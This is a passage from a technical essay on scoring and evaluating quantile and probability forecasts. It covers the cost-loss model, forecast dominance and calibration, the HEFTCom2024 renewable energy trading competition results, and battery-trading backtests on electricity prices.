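A company that finds a whole curve impractical can split the score by region instead. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) divides the range of outcomes into intervals and gives each its own consistent score. To calculate the pinball loss above 50 MWh, the company raises every forecast and outcome below 50 to 50 and then computes the loss as usual. In the example, forecast A's entire loss of 1.0 comes from below 50, and forecast B's entire loss of 2.5 comes from above it. Taggart also compares two simulated systems that have nearly the same mean squared error, though one is significantly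 better below 10 and the other is significantly better above it. Weighted scores of this kind can also be used to train a model.

Scoring only the occasions when something extreme happened is simpler, but it rewards exaggeration. Taggart shows that if a weather agency scores only hours with at least 20 mm of rain, a forecaster does best by predicting the amount as if it were certain to reach 20 mm, however unlikely that is.

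### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists usually describe threshold decisions with the cost-loss model. A user can pay a cost C for protection against an event, or go without and suffer a loss L if the event happens. Protection is worthwhile if the event's probability is above C/L. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues show that this rule is the same as buying protection when the quantile forecast at the critical level, again 1 − C/L, reaches the threshold that defines the event.

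Suppose protecting a building site from flooding costs £100 a day and an unprotected flood costs £1,000. The manager should put up barriers when the 0.9 quantile forecast of rainfall reaches the amount that floods the site. As in Quinn's bet, but with larger sums, needless barriers cause a regret of £100 and a missed flood causes a regret of £900.

The usual measure of a forecast's value in this model is the share of the possible savings that it achieves. If the site would flood on 10% of days, a manager without a forecast pays £100 a day on average, either by always protecting the site or by never doing so. A perfect forecast would reduce this to £10. With a forecast that leads the manager to protect the site on 80% of flood days and 10% of dry days, the average daily cost is £37, made up of £8 for protection on flood days, £20 for missed floods and £9 for false alarms. The forecast's value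 is therefore (100 − 37)/(100 − 10) = 0.7. A forecast's value is highest when the event's frequency equals the user's cost-loss ratio, as here, because the long-run frequency then gives no guidance on whether to protect.

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also calculate the overall value across all thresholds. If the cost-loss ratio is the same at every threshold, this value equals the quantile skill score, the percentage reduction in pinball loss compared with always issuing the long-run quantile. Pinball loss therefore measures value for someone who faces the whole series of decisions with equal stakes, but the value at a single threshold can be quite different.

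Which forecast is more useful also depends on whether users correct for bias before acting. In a simulation, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues drew each outcome around a known signal with a standard deviation of 1, and compared a correct forecast with one that was always 0.75 too low. The expected pinball loss at the median is 0.40 for the correct forecast and 0.51 for the biased one. A user who acts on the forecasts as given does better with the correct one. But a user who has noticed the bias can lower the decision threshold by 0.75 for the biased forecast and make the same decisions as with the correct one. A company that recalibrates its forecasts should therefore compare them after recalibration.

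Quinn's bet and the cost-loss model both have fixed stakes. If the gain grows with the outcome, a quantile may be the wrong forecast. Ehm and colleagues give the example of Eve, who can pay a fixed price for an uncertain return. Suppose the price is £30 and the return is £100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The expected profit is £10, so investing is worthwhile on average. Forecasting the median return, which is zero, gives the lowest possible expected pinball loss but would lead Eve to turn the investment down. Without taxes, Eve needs a forecast of the mean return. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) covers investments with capped profits and losses, for which the right forecast lies between a quantile and a mean-like quantity.

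### When one forecast is better for everyone

Some forecasts do dominate others, and in a few cases we can tell this in advance from theory. A quantile forecast is ideal for a set of information if it is the true quantile of the outcome given that information. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that if two forecasts are ideal and one uses all the other's information and more, the better-informed forecast has an expected score at least as good under every strictly consistent score. Ehm and colleagues restate this as dominance, so the result covers every threshold.

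The proof relies on the definition of consistency, under which an ideal forecast has the best expected score among all forecasts that use the same information. A better-informed forecaster could ignore the extra information and issue the less-informed forecast, so that forecast cannot have a better expected score than the better-informed ideal forecast. This is why the forecaster who knew the state of the weather dominates the climatological one in the simulation described earlier.

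According to Ehm and colleagues, Tsyplakov (2014) extended the result to less-informed forecasts that are not ideal. An ideal forecast dominates any forecast computed from its information, including one from a badly built model.

More information does not always help a particular user. Holzmann and Eulert give an example in which a coin toss decides which of two normal distributions the outcome comes from, and both have the same quantile at the level of interest. For instance, one could have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other mean −1.28 and standard deviation 2, so that both have a 0.9 quantile of 1.28. A forecaster who learns the result of the toss can issue a better distribution and will have a lower expected CRPS, but a trader who acts only on the 0.9 quantile gains nothing from knowing the result.

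One forecast can also dominate another when both are poor. Ehm and colleagues show that if one forecast always lies between the true quantile and the other forecast, it is at least as good for every decision-maker. For example, a forecaster who reads the weather signal with the wrong sign might issue a median of −5 when the true median is 5. The climatological median of 0 is always between the two, so it dominates, even though it contains no information about the day.

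### Misspecified models and different information

These conditions rarely hold for real forecasts. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, lists three requirements for a ranking under one consistent score to hold under all of them:

- one forecaster has all the information that the other has;
- the models contain no estimation error;
- the models are correctly specified, meaning that their form allows them to produce the true quantile or mean.

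If any of these fails, the ranking can depend on the score. Patton considers such dependence the norm in realistic settings.

Different information can cause a reversal even if both forecasters make the best use of what they know. Suppose half of a wind farm's hours are calm, with outputs of 10, 20 or 30 MWh equally likely, and half are windy, with outputs of 100, 150 or 200 MWh equally likely. Everyone knows which kind of hour is coming. A calm-weather specialist can predict the exact output in calm hours but can only issue the median, 150 MWh, in windy ones. A strong-wind specialist predicts windy hours exactly and issues the median of 20 MWh in calm ones.

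The strong-wind specialist's average pinball loss at the median is 1.7, 80% lower than the calm-weather specialist's 8.3. But a user with a threshold of 15 MWh never makes a mistake with the calm-weather specialist, whereas with the strong-wind specialist the same user acts in every calm hour, and a third of those actions are mistakes. Both specialists are ideal given what they know, and a forecaster with both kinds of knowledge would dominate them.

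The models behind the earlier forecasts of 14 and 110 are both misspecified, but they err in different parts of the range, so each is worse for different users. Estimation error has a similar effect. A richer model with the right form may still do worse than a simple one at some thresholds because its coefficients are estimated from a short record.

Patton illustrates the problem with forecasts of US inflation. Under squared error, Federal Reserve staff forecasts beat a survey of professional forecasters, which beat a survey of consumers. Under other scores that are also consistent for the mean but penalize errors in one direction more heavily, the rankings switched. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) has a small example with two forecasts of shares that add up to one, where one forecast does better under squared error and the other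 does better under a version of the logarithmic score. These examples concern means and shares, but Patton's introduction extends the argument to quantiles, and the wind farm example above shows the same effect at the median.

Patton's results describe expected scores. On a finite record, two scores can also rank forecasts differently by chance, so a company that sees this may not know whether the cause is chance or the effect Patton describes.

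Patton concludes that forecasters should know in advance both the quantity to forecast and the exact score. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) adds that the score should reflect the costs of errors if the decision-maker knows them. Otherwise, people should at least fix the score before looking at the data, so that nobody can choose one that favours their own model. A public weather service cannot easily match its score to costs because its users' costs differ. Ehm and colleagues recommend the Murphy diagram for such cases.

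### Every decision has its own proper score

Practically every decision has its own proper scoring rule, so requiring a score to be proper does not give a single ranking of forecasts. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast skill is not decision skill*, explain how to construct such a rule from any bounded cost function, drawing on work by Hu and Wu (2024) and by Hartline and colleagues (2025). The forecast's score is the cost, once the outcome is known, of the action that had the lowest expected cost under that forecast.

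This score is proper for any bounded cost function. A forecaster who reports what they believe leads the user to the action with the lowest expected cost under those beliefs, so no other report can lead to an action that the forecaster expects to cost less.

Properness therefore does not determine whose costs the score represents. Raeth and Ludwig point out that the CRPS also corresponds to some cost function, so ranking forecasts by CRPS implicitly assumes that this function suits the task. They instead compare weather models on costs for frost protection, heat protection and wind power. But the score of a single decision is usually not strictly proper. For the user with a threshold of 12 MWh, forecasts of 13 and 130 MWh always score the same, so a forecaster paid by that score has no reason to distinguish between them.

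Raeth and Ludwig also check whether a forecast predicts its user's costs correctly, a property called decision calibration. If the site manager's forecasts imply an average cost of £20 a day and the actual cost is £37, the cost gap is £17. The gap matters for budgeting, but a small gap does not imply good decisions. A forecast that gives a 10% chance of flooding every day has no gap, because it implies a cost of £100 and the manager will pay £100 on average. Raeth and Ludwig therefore look for both a small gap and a low cost.

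### What calibration guarantees

A forecaster can give users some guarantee about their earnings without knowing their costs. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) study probability forecasts of repeated yes-or-no events, such as rain. They compare each user's earnings with what that user would have earned from the base-rate forecast, which always states the event's overall frequency.

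Users can do worse with a forecast that scores well than with the base rate. In one example, the event happens in every round of the first half and in none of the second. The forecaster always states a probability of 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 or 0), averages 0.20. The base-rate forecast of 0.5 scores worse, at 0.25.

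A user can bet on the event, gaining 0.9 if it happens and losing 0.1 if it does not, or take the other side of the same bet. Betting on the event is right whenever its probability is at least 0.1. A user who trusts the base-rate forecast bets on the event every time and earns 0.4 per round. A user who trusts the forecaster with the better Brier score sometimes takes the other side and earns 0.3 per round. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for every bounded proper score, some forecaster can match the base-rate forecast on that score and still leave some user considerably worse off.

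The problem in the example is poor calibration. When the forecaster states 0, the event still happens 20% of the time, above the user's cut-off of 10%. If the forecaster said 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1, the user would always bet on the event and earn 0.4 again.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, no user's total regret relative to the base rate can exceed four times the calibration error. This error is the sum, over all stated probabilities, of the absolute difference between the number of events each probability implies and the number that happened. The bound can be quite loose. In the example, the calibration error is 0.2 per round, so the bound is 0.8 per round, while the user's regret is only 0.1.

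Calibration is sufficient for this guarantee but not necessary. Kleinberg and colleagues start from a constant forecast of 0.5 and move each forecast slightly towards the result, by a different amount each time. No forecast then occurs twice, so the calibration error is very large, but no user is worse off. They therefore define the U-calibration error as the largest regret under any bounded proper score. Their algorithm keeps the expected U-calibration error to the order of √T over T rounds, even for the most difficult sequence of events. No algorithm can do this for the ordinary calibration error, which in the worst case grows at least as fast as T^0.528.

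Perfect calibration also means that no user, whatever their payoffs, can gain by reinterpreting the forecasts. Among all rounds with a stated probability of 0.2, the event happens 20% of the time, so the best action for a 20% chance is also the best fixed action for those rounds.

A similar argument works for quantiles, but only if the forecasts are calibrated at each forecast value separately. Suppose a model's 0.9-quantile forecast is 20 MWh half the time and 180 MWh the other half. Output exceeds the forecast 20% of the time when the forecast is 20 MWh and never when it is 180 MWh, so the model is calibrated overall. When the forecast is 20 MWh, Quinn would decline a bet on output above 20 MWh, although the bet has an expected profit of £10. If output exceeded the forecast 10% of the time at each value, Quinn could safely rely on it. A forecast above θ would mean at least a 10% chance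 of output exceeding θ, and a forecast at or below θ would mean at most a 10% chance.

These guarantees do not show which of two calibrated forecasts is better. A forecast that always states the long-run frequency has no calibration error, but it is the benchmark itself, so its users gain nothing over the benchmark. The two wind specialists are also calibrated, and each is better for some users. The guarantees also assume that a user's payoff is a fixed function of the action and the outcome, but a wind farm's payoff also depends on the imbalance price, which changes from period to period.

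## A live competition: forecasting and selling wind and solar power in Britain

In the Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024 (HEFTCom2024), teams forecast the output of a large British wind and solar portfolio every day for three months and decided how much of it to sell a day ahead. Teams with a lower average pinball score usually earned more, although the revenue formula did not include the pinball loss. But there were notable exceptions, and a good trading strategy could make up for a considerably worse forecast.

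### Ninety days of forecasts and bids

The portfolio combined Hornsea 1, a 1.2 GW offshore wind farm, with all the solar capacity in the East of England, about 2.4 GW. By 09:20 UTC each day from 19 February to 18 May 2024, teams submitted quantile forecasts at nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and the amount they wanted to sell, for every half-hour of the next day. The sales were hypothetical, but the organisers calculated revenue from actual output and actual British prices. Browell and colleagues, who ran the competition, modelled it partly on the M6 competition, which had scored both forecasts and investment decisions.

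In a live competition, unlike a test on past data, nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts are due, so no team can fit its model to them, even by accident. But competing also takes a lot of work. More than 170 teams registered, 66 submitted at least once and only 24 finished. Teams could miss up to five submissions, and the organisers filled the gaps with a simple benchmark (Browell, 2024, *Hybrid Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition*, the competition's web page). Some of the teams that dropped out missed more than 80 of the 90 days, so their results are mostly those of the benchmark and are much less informative than the results of the 24 finishers.

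A fault in Hornsea 1's export cable reduced the wind farm's output from 19 January, and the organisers restarted the competition to give everyone time to adapt. The benchmark did not account for the fault and did very poorly. On 23 March the wind farm also stopped for seven hours because wholesale prices were negative, which none of the teams predicted.

### Selling at a single imbalance price

Britain has had a single imbalance price since November 2015. It is usually above the day-ahead price when the whole system is short of electricity and below it when the system has a surplus. A wind farm that produces more than it sold therefore gains from its imbalance when the system is short and loses when there is a surplus. The opposite is true for a farm that produces less than it sold. Under two-price settlement, by contrast, an imbalance can only cost money.

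*Risk Constrained Trading Strategies for Stochastic Generation with a Single-Price Balancing Market* (Browell, 2017) works out how much a producer too small to affect prices should sell a day ahead. Suppose the day-ahead price is £60 per MWh, and the imbalance price will be £90 if the system is short and £45 if it is not. Each MWh sold a day ahead earns £60 but gives up the imbalance price. If the probability of a shortage is one third, the expected imbalance price is also £60, so the amount sold does not change the producer's expected revenue. The producer should sell as much as the rules allow if the probability is lower, and nothing if it is higher.

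This decision does not depend on the output forecast. Browell therefore observes that such a producer has only a weak incentive to forecast its output accurately. The forecast becomes useful if the producer wants to limit its risk, for example by keeping every sale within a fixed distance of expected output.

Selling all or nothing is riskier for a large producer, because its own imbalance moves the price. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2025), in *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme*, tested this with data from a Belgian offshore wind farm for the first half of 2024. They gave every strategy the actual prices in advance, so errors in price forecasts didn't affect the results. When they left the historical imbalance prices unchanged, strategies that allowed larger imbalances earned more, and selling all or nothing earned the most.

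The researchers then added the farm's imbalance to that of the whole system and recalculated the price from the balancing offers that power companies had made. Selling all or nothing now lost a substantial amount of money over the half-year. The farm's capacity was over 100 MW, while the Belgian system's imbalance was smaller than 100 MW in either direction almost 58% of the time. The farm could therefore turn a system shortage into a surplus and change its reward into a penalty. A strategy with a quarter of the maximum risk allowance still earned more than selling the expected output.

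HEFTCom2024 included a simple version of this effect. Each MWh of a team's surplus lowered the imbalance price it received by £0.07 per MWh, and each MWh of shortfall raised the price it paid by the same amount. The organisers estimated this figure from recent data on the British system's total imbalance and the imbalance price. Teams' sales did not affect the day-ahead price.

### The revenue formula

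For each half-hour, let x be the amount a team sold, y the portfolio's output, πD the day-ahead price and πS the published imbalance price. The team's revenue was

R = x × πD + (y − x) × (πS − 0.07 × (y − x)).

This is the earlier formula for a wind farm's profit, with the team's own effect on the imbalance price added.

Suppose the price spread, πS − πD, is £7. Holding back one MWh from the day-ahead sale then gains almost £7. But every further MWh also lowers the price of the whole surplus, so the gain from the next MWh falls by £0.14 each time. It reaches zero at a surplus of 7/0.14 = 50 MWh. In general, the best sale in hindsight is

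x* = y − (πS − πD)/0.14.

The best sale is therefore below the output when the spread is positive and above it when the spread is negative. (One sentence in the organisers' paper states the opposite, but their formula gives this result.) With an output of 1,000 MWh, a day-ahead price of £60 and an imbalance price of £67, the best sale is 950 MWh.

| Amount sold | Day-ahead revenue | Imbalance price after the team's effect | Imbalance revenue | Total |
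|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 MWh | £57,000 | £63.50 | £3,175 | £60,175 |
| 1,000 MWh | £60,000 | £67.00 | £0 | £60,000 |
| 1,050 MWh | £63,000 | £70.50 | −£3,525 | £59,475 |

Substituting x* into the formula and collecting terms gives

revenue = best possible revenue − 0.07 × (x − x*)².

In the table, a sale of 1,000 MWh is 50 MWh away from the best sale and loses 0.07 × 50² = £175. A sale of 1,050 MWh is 100 MWh away and loses £700.

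Unlike the pinball loss, this cost depends on the distance from the best sale, which is usually not the actual output. If the three amounts in the table were median forecasts, 1,000 would have a pinball loss of zero, and 950 and 1,050 would both have a loss of 25. Yet selling 950 earned the most, £700 more than selling 1,050.

The cost also grows with the square of the distance, so rare large errors cost much more than frequent small ones. Suppose the spread is zero and two teams sell their median forecasts. The first team's forecast is always wrong by 40 MWh, while the second team's is wrong by 10 MWh in three half-hours out of four and by 110 MWh in the fourth. The second team has the lower average pinball loss at the median, 17.5 against 20, but its errors cost an average of £217 per half-hour, compared with £112 for the first team.

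A team does not know the output or the prices when it bids. Because the cost is a squared distance, expected revenue is highest when the team sells the mean of x*, which is the expected output minus the expected spread divided by 0.14. The team therefore needs a forecast of the mean output rather than a quantile. The outer quantiles count towards the average pinball score, but they affect the best bid only if they change the estimate of the mean.

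In practice, selling the mean forecast instead of the median made little difference to earnings. GEB, a student team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, compared the two after the competition. *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024* (Pu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that selling the median forecast would have earned £87.62m over the competition period, while selling the mean forecast, which was trained on squared error, would have earned £87.63m. On data from February to August 2023, the gain was larger but still only 0.1%, from £305.94m to £306.26m.

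### Errors shared with the market

If a team sells its forecast and makes no adjustment for prices, its revenue is

πD × y − spread × error − 0.07 × error²,

where the error is the forecast minus the output. The last term depends only on the size of the error. The middle term depends on whether the error and the spread have the same sign, and it can be much larger.

Suppose a team's forecasts are always wrong by 100 MWh, half the time too high and half the time too low, and the spread is always either £20 or −£20. The median pinball loss is 50 MWh in each of the following cases:

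- If the forecast is too high whenever the spread is positive and too low whenever it is negative, the errors cost £2,700 per half-hour.
- If the errors are unrelated to the spread, they cost £700 on average.
- If the forecast is too low whenever the spread is positive and too high whenever it is negative, the team earns £1,300 more than with a perfect forecast.

Many traders use the same weather models, so a team that sells too much often does so when the whole system is short. This is the most expensive case, because the team has to buy back its shortfall at a high price. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (Stylpnopoulos, Browell and colleagues, 2026) includes errors in renewable energy forecasts among the influences on the British imbalance price, along with demand, power station outages and other market prices.

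A forecast can therefore be worth more because its errors differ from everyone else's. The pinball loss does not measure this difference, because it is calculated only from one team's forecasts and the actual output.

Teams could also try to forecast the spread itself. Pu and colleagues show that a £10 error in the spread forecast and an error of about 71 MWh in the output forecast each cost £357 per half-hour. If a team makes both errors, they can partly cancel or make each other worse, depending on their signs.

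The spread is difficult to predict a day ahead because it depends on imbalances that have not happened yet, and the teams' price data were four to five days old. GEB used the average spread at each time of day over the previous two months. In its test on the competition period, this raised revenue from £87.62m to £88.00m. Several standard time-series models for the spread produced only £87.62m to £87.76m because they were too sensitive to random fluctuations.

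Better information becomes available closer to delivery. Stylpnopoulos and colleagues used prices from trades in the last two hours before trading closes to reduce the pinball loss of existing imbalance price forecasts by 7.5% an hour before delivery and by 20% at 15.5 minutes before. Teams in HEFTCom2024 could not trade on such late information because every bid was final the morning before.

### The results

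SVK, a team from the Swedish grid operator Svenska kraftnät, won the forecasting and trading prizes. Its average pinball score was 22.18 MWh and its revenue was £88.88m. The benchmark scored 53.58 MWh and earned £82.23m.

The two rankings were similar overall. The 24 finishers form 276 possible pairs, and in 243 of them (88%) the team with the lower pinball score also earned more. The agreement was weaker among the 13 best forecasters, where this was true of 62 out of 78 pairs (79%). The second figure is more relevant to a company choosing between several good forecasts.

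Browell and colleagues fitted a straight line to revenue and average pinball score, leaving out outliers and teams with a score above 31 MWh. Revenue was £0.18m lower (95% confidence interval £0.11m to £0.25m) for each additional MWh of pinball score, and £0.18m is about 0.2% of the winner's revenue. The line predicts a difference of about £1.4m between SVK and the weakest forecaster included, which scored 30.04 MWh.

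A team that sold exactly what the portfolio went on to produce would have earned £92.0m, only about £3.1m more than SVK. Knowing both output and prices in advance would have let a team choose the best sale in every half-hour and earn £105.2m. Knowing the spread as well as output was therefore worth a further £13.2m, but most of that was out of reach because nobody can predict the spread nearly that well.

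Even so, some teams gained from adjusting their bids. SVK, GEB and Ihubex, another student team, each earned over £500,000 more than they would have by selling their own median forecasts. No other team gained more than about £150,000. At £0.18m per MWh, £500,000 corresponds to a 2.8 MWh reduction in pinball score, which is just under 10% of Ihubex's score and more than 10% of SVK's and GEB's.

### How the leading teams earned their revenue

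| Team | Average pinball score (MWh) | Revenue (£m) | What it sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 22.18 | 88.88 | The output of a model trained on past best bids |
| UI BUD | 23.18 | 88.07 | Mostly its median forecast |
| Rnt | 24.64 | 88.29 | Mostly its median forecast |
| GEB | 25.16 | 88.18 | Later on, a forecast adjusted for the usual spread |
| BridgeForCast | 25.34 | 87.67 | Mostly its median forecast |
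| Ihubex | 29.22 | 87.64 | A forecast adjusted using price forecasts |

SVK combined forecasts based on three weather models, including one from the Norwegian weather service that the organisers had not supplied. In the team's tests on 2023 data, the extra model reduced the pinball score by 8%. For trading, SVK calculated which sales would have been best in the past and trained a model to predict them from the team's output forecasts, the time of day and year, and average prices. The team therefore did not need a separate forecast of the spread for each half-hour.

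SVK's bids were on the profitable side of its median forecast in 56.0% of half-hours. Errors in the output forecast often outweighed these adjustments, so its actual imbalance was on the profitable side only 51.5% of the time. This was still the highest share of any team, and even a small advantage adds up over 4,320 half-hours.

In *The HEFTCom2024 winning model*, Olauson, Viotti and Huss (2026) credit the trading win of their team, SVK, mainly to accurate forecasts, but note that SVK also earned more than the trend among its competitors would suggest. A line fitted to the other 12 teams in the organisers' regression predicts earnings of about £88.4m for a team with SVK's pinball score. SVK earned about £0.5m more than that, which is close to the minimum the organisers say it gained by adjusting its bids.

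Errors shared with the market can make the revenue ranking differ from the pinball ranking, as happened with Rnt and UI BUD. Both mostly sold their median forecasts. UI BUD had a 6% lower pinball score, so the regression line predicts about £0.26m more revenue for it than for Rnt, but it earned £0.22m less.

Rnt's forecasts came from the company's own AI weather models, which few traders used. Its imbalance was on the profitable side 48.9% of the time, two percentage points more than for other teams that sold their median forecast. This figure should be about 50% if a team's errors are unbiased and unrelated to the spread, so even Rnt was slightly below the level expected without shared errors. Browell and colleagues attribute Rnt's second place in trading to its two-point advantage over those teams. Their explanation fits the revenue formula well, but some of the advantage could be luck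 because neighbouring half-hours tend to have similar errors and prices.

UI BUD's forecasts were also biased. They were too high on average, especially at night, and the team sold 3% more electricity than the portfolio produced. UI BUD had the best daytime pinball score, 30.60 MWh against SVK's 30.88, but its night score was worse than SVK's, at 15.74 MWh against 13.48.

Ihubex came twelfth in forecasting and seventh in trading. It used several models to forecast prices and applied rules of thumb to balance revenue against risk. It earned only £0.03m less than BridgeForCast, whose pinball score was 13% lower. Ihubex started badly but earned more than anyone else in April and May. It adjusted its bids in the right direction 57.5% of the time, slightly more often than SVK. But because its output forecasts were less accurate than SVK's, its imbalance was on the profitable side only 50.3% of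 the time.

These adjustments made revenue less steady. In the worst 5% of half-hours, Ihubex lost at least £818, SVK at least £591 and Rnt at least £43. The average loss in those half-hours was about £5,500 for Ihubex, £4,500 for SVK and £4,700 for Rnt, so SVK had more moderate losses than Rnt but no worse extreme ones. Most teams that adjusted their bids sold slightly more than they produced, which is risky because the imbalance price can rise steeply when the system is short of power.

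The LSEG Power Team was the largest exception among the good forecasters. It came sixth in forecasting with a pinball score of 25.74 MWh but earned £85.71m, about £2m less than BridgeForCast, whose pinball score was almost the same. LSEG missed no submissions, so benchmark entries cannot explain the difference.

### How much the regression can show

The teams in the regression differ in more than their forecasts. A team with more time, experience or computing power may both forecast and trade better, and the slope of the regression line would then partly reflect better trading. Calculating what each team would have earned by selling its own median forecast, and comparing those revenues with the pinball scores, would reduce this problem. The published submissions contain the data for this, but the regression uses actual revenues.

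A rough calculation suggests that better forecasts alone could produce a slope of about the observed size, though better trading skill may also have contributed. Suppose a team sells its median forecast, and its errors are unrelated to the spread and follow the same normal distribution in every half-hour. An average pinball score of 25 MWh then corresponds to a standard deviation of 81 MWh, and a score of 26 MWh to 84 MWh. Over the whole competition, the extra squared error would cost about £0.16m, close to the £0.18m in the regression. Real errors are larger on some days than on others, which would raise the cost somewhat for the same pinball score.

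The sample is also small, since by the published results only 13 teams met the conditions for the regression. Including LSEG, which the regression left out, changes the slope only slightly, to £0.16m per MWh, but the 95% confidence interval then includes zero, running from a fall of £0.33m to a rise of £0.02m. Excluding a team whose problem was probably its trading may be justified, but it makes the link look more reliable than it was, because poor trading is one way a good forecast can fail to earn money. Leaving out SVK instead lowers the slope to £0.15m, with an interval that excludes zero.

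All the teams also faced the same weather and prices, so the confidence interval reflects only how much teams differed around the line in one spring. A winter with more storms and higher prices could give a different slope. Trading ranks changed much more during the competition than forecasting ranks, as Ihubex's late recovery shows. GEB's later test also suggests that small differences in revenue are unreliable. Its finished method had a lower pinball score than its live entries (24.29 MWh against 25.16) but would have earned slightly less, £88.00m instead of £88.18m.

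The slope also depends on the assumed price effect. Browell and colleagues acknowledge that the real relationship between system imbalance and price is uncertain and nonlinear. *Learn to Bid as a Price-Maker Wind Power Producer* (2025), which studies a hypothetical trader selling wind power from part of Germany, estimates the effect separately for each day. It also recalculates the day-ahead price after changing the trader's bid, whereas HEFTCom2024 held that price fixed even for sales of up to 1,800 MWh in a half-hour.

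If the figure were £0.035 instead of £0.07, the squared-error cost of a given output forecast would halve, while the gain from knowing the spread would double. In the example with a £7 spread, the best surplus would be 100 MWh instead of 50, and it would earn £350 more than selling the exact output, rather than £175 more. For a producer too small to affect the price, the squared-error cost disappears. For a team that sells its forecast, a more accurate output forecast would then raise average revenue only if it also made the errors less closely related to the spread.

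## Backtests: trading on electricity price forecasts

A backtest applies a fixed trading rule to past prices and calculates what each forecast would have earned. Because the rule is the same for every forecast, trading skill cannot distort the comparison as it could in HEFTCom2024. A backtest can also cover several years instead of one spring. Backtests of electricity price forecasts usually simulate trading with a battery. In some of these tests, the forecasts with the lowest pinball loss also earned the most, while in others a significantly better score brought no extra profit.

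### The quantile-based trading strategy

*Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (Uniejewski, 2024) proposed a trading strategy that several other backtests use. The trader owns a 2.5 MWh battery that must always hold at least 0.5 MWh. They trade 1 MWh at a time and try to end each day with 1 MWh to sell and room for 1 MWh more. Charging and discharging are each 90% efficient, so storing 1 MWh takes 1.11 MWh from the grid, and discharging it delivers 0.9 MWh.

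Before each day-ahead auction, the trader takes three steps:

1. Find the hours with the lowest and the highest median price forecast for the next day.
2. Choose a prediction interval, for example 80%. In the cheap hour, offer to buy at any price up to the 0.9 quantile forecast. In the expensive hour, offer to sell at any price down to the 0.1 quantile forecast.
3. Wait for the auction. An order within its limit trades at the auction price, not at the limit.

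Suppose the median forecast is €30 per MWh at 3:00 and €90 at 19:00, and the trader sets a buy limit of €45 and a sell limit of €70. If the auction prices turn out to be €35 and €85, both orders succeed. The trader pays 35 / 0.9 = €38.89, receives 0.9 × 85 = €76.50 and earns €37.61.

If the evening price is only €60, the sale fails and the battery ends the day full. The next day, the trader adds a sale without a price limit in the best hour before the regular purchase. If only the purchase fails, the battery ends the day empty, and the trader adds a purchase without a price limit before the next regular sale. If both orders fail, nothing changes. The usual benchmark is a trader who buys in the hour with the lowest predicted price and sells in the hour with the highest, without price limits.

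Under this rule, a lower pinball loss can lead to a worse trade. At an auction price of €35, a 0.9 quantile forecast of €45 has a loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. A forecast of €34 has a lower loss, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but the purchase fails. A forecast of €60 has a loss of 2.5 but yields the same profit as the forecast of €45, because the trader pays €35 either way.

Errors that shift every hour's forecast by the same amount may also not reduce profit. If every forecast in the example were €10 higher, the trader would choose the same two hours and set limits of €55 and €80, and both orders would still succeed. The profit would be the same, even though the pinball losses could be much higher.

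Battery trading has no critical level like the newsvendor's, because the highest price worth paying depends on what the energy will earn later. If the evening sale brings in €76.50, buying is profitable at any morning price below €68.85. With a limit of €45, the trader would refuse to buy at €50, even though buying at that price and selling in the evening would earn €20.94. The next section covers a proof that this strategy can reward false forecasts.

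The limits matter less as the interval widens. With calibrated forecasts and a 98% interval, each order fails on about one day in a hundred, so profit depends almost entirely on the hours chosen using the median forecasts.

### Germany and Spain: broad agreement

Uniejewski tested the strategy on German and Spanish prices for 2,377 days, from June 2017 to December 2023. Nine methods turned the same five price forecasts into 99 percentiles. Three estimated the percentiles from the past errors of an average forecast. The other six used quantile regression, which fits each percentile by minimising the pinball loss. Three of those six also smoothed the corner of the loss function. Smoothing usually widens the intervals, which helped because most methods produced intervals that were too narrow. The 90% intervals from basic quantile regression contained 84% of prices, while those from the best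 smoothed version contained 88% in Germany and 89% in Spain.

The table shows five of the nine methods, with pinball losses in euros per MWh.

| Method | Germany, all 99 levels | Germany, 10 outermost levels | Spain, all 99 levels | Spain, 10 outermost levels | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed regression, one per price forecast, then averaged | 5.782 | 1.705 | 3.679 | 1.124 | Highest on average |
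| Smoothed regression on all five forecasts at once | 5.844 | 1.801 | 3.713 | 1.192 | One of the two lowest |
| Average forecast plus past errors | 5.856 | 1.794 | 3.716 | 1.178 | In between |
| Average forecast plus or minus past absolute errors | 5.873 | 1.779 | 3.723 | 1.168 | In between |
| Basic regression on all five forecasts at once | 5.869 | 1.845 | 3.727 | 1.214 | One of the two lowest |

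The method with the lowest pinball loss in both markets also earned the most on average. It had a clear lead in Spain but was only among the best in Germany. In Spain, with a 94% interval, it earned up to 3.5% more per MWh than trading without limits.

The rankings by loss and profit agreed less further down. The smoothed regression on all five forecasts had the fifth-lowest average loss of the nine methods in both markets but was one of the two least profitable. By loss at the ten outermost levels, it ranked seventh in Germany and eighth in Spain, closer to its rank by profit. The strategy sets its limits at outer levels, so a score that concentrates on them may be more relevant here than the average over all 99. However, nine methods built on the same price forecasts provide only weak evidence for this, and Serafin and Uniejewski's test of the loss at the traded levels, described earlier,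 found no such advantage.

### Ireland: agreement in one market only

In *Optimizing Quantile-based Trading Strategies in Electricity Arbitrage*, O'Connor, Collins and colleagues (2024) simulated 12 months of trading with a 1 MWh battery in the Irish day-ahead and balancing markets. The balancing market corrects differences between supply and demand close to delivery, and its prices are much more volatile than day-ahead prices. In their most profitable strategy, the battery could trade several times a day, and the trader also used the chosen pair of quantiles to select the trading periods.

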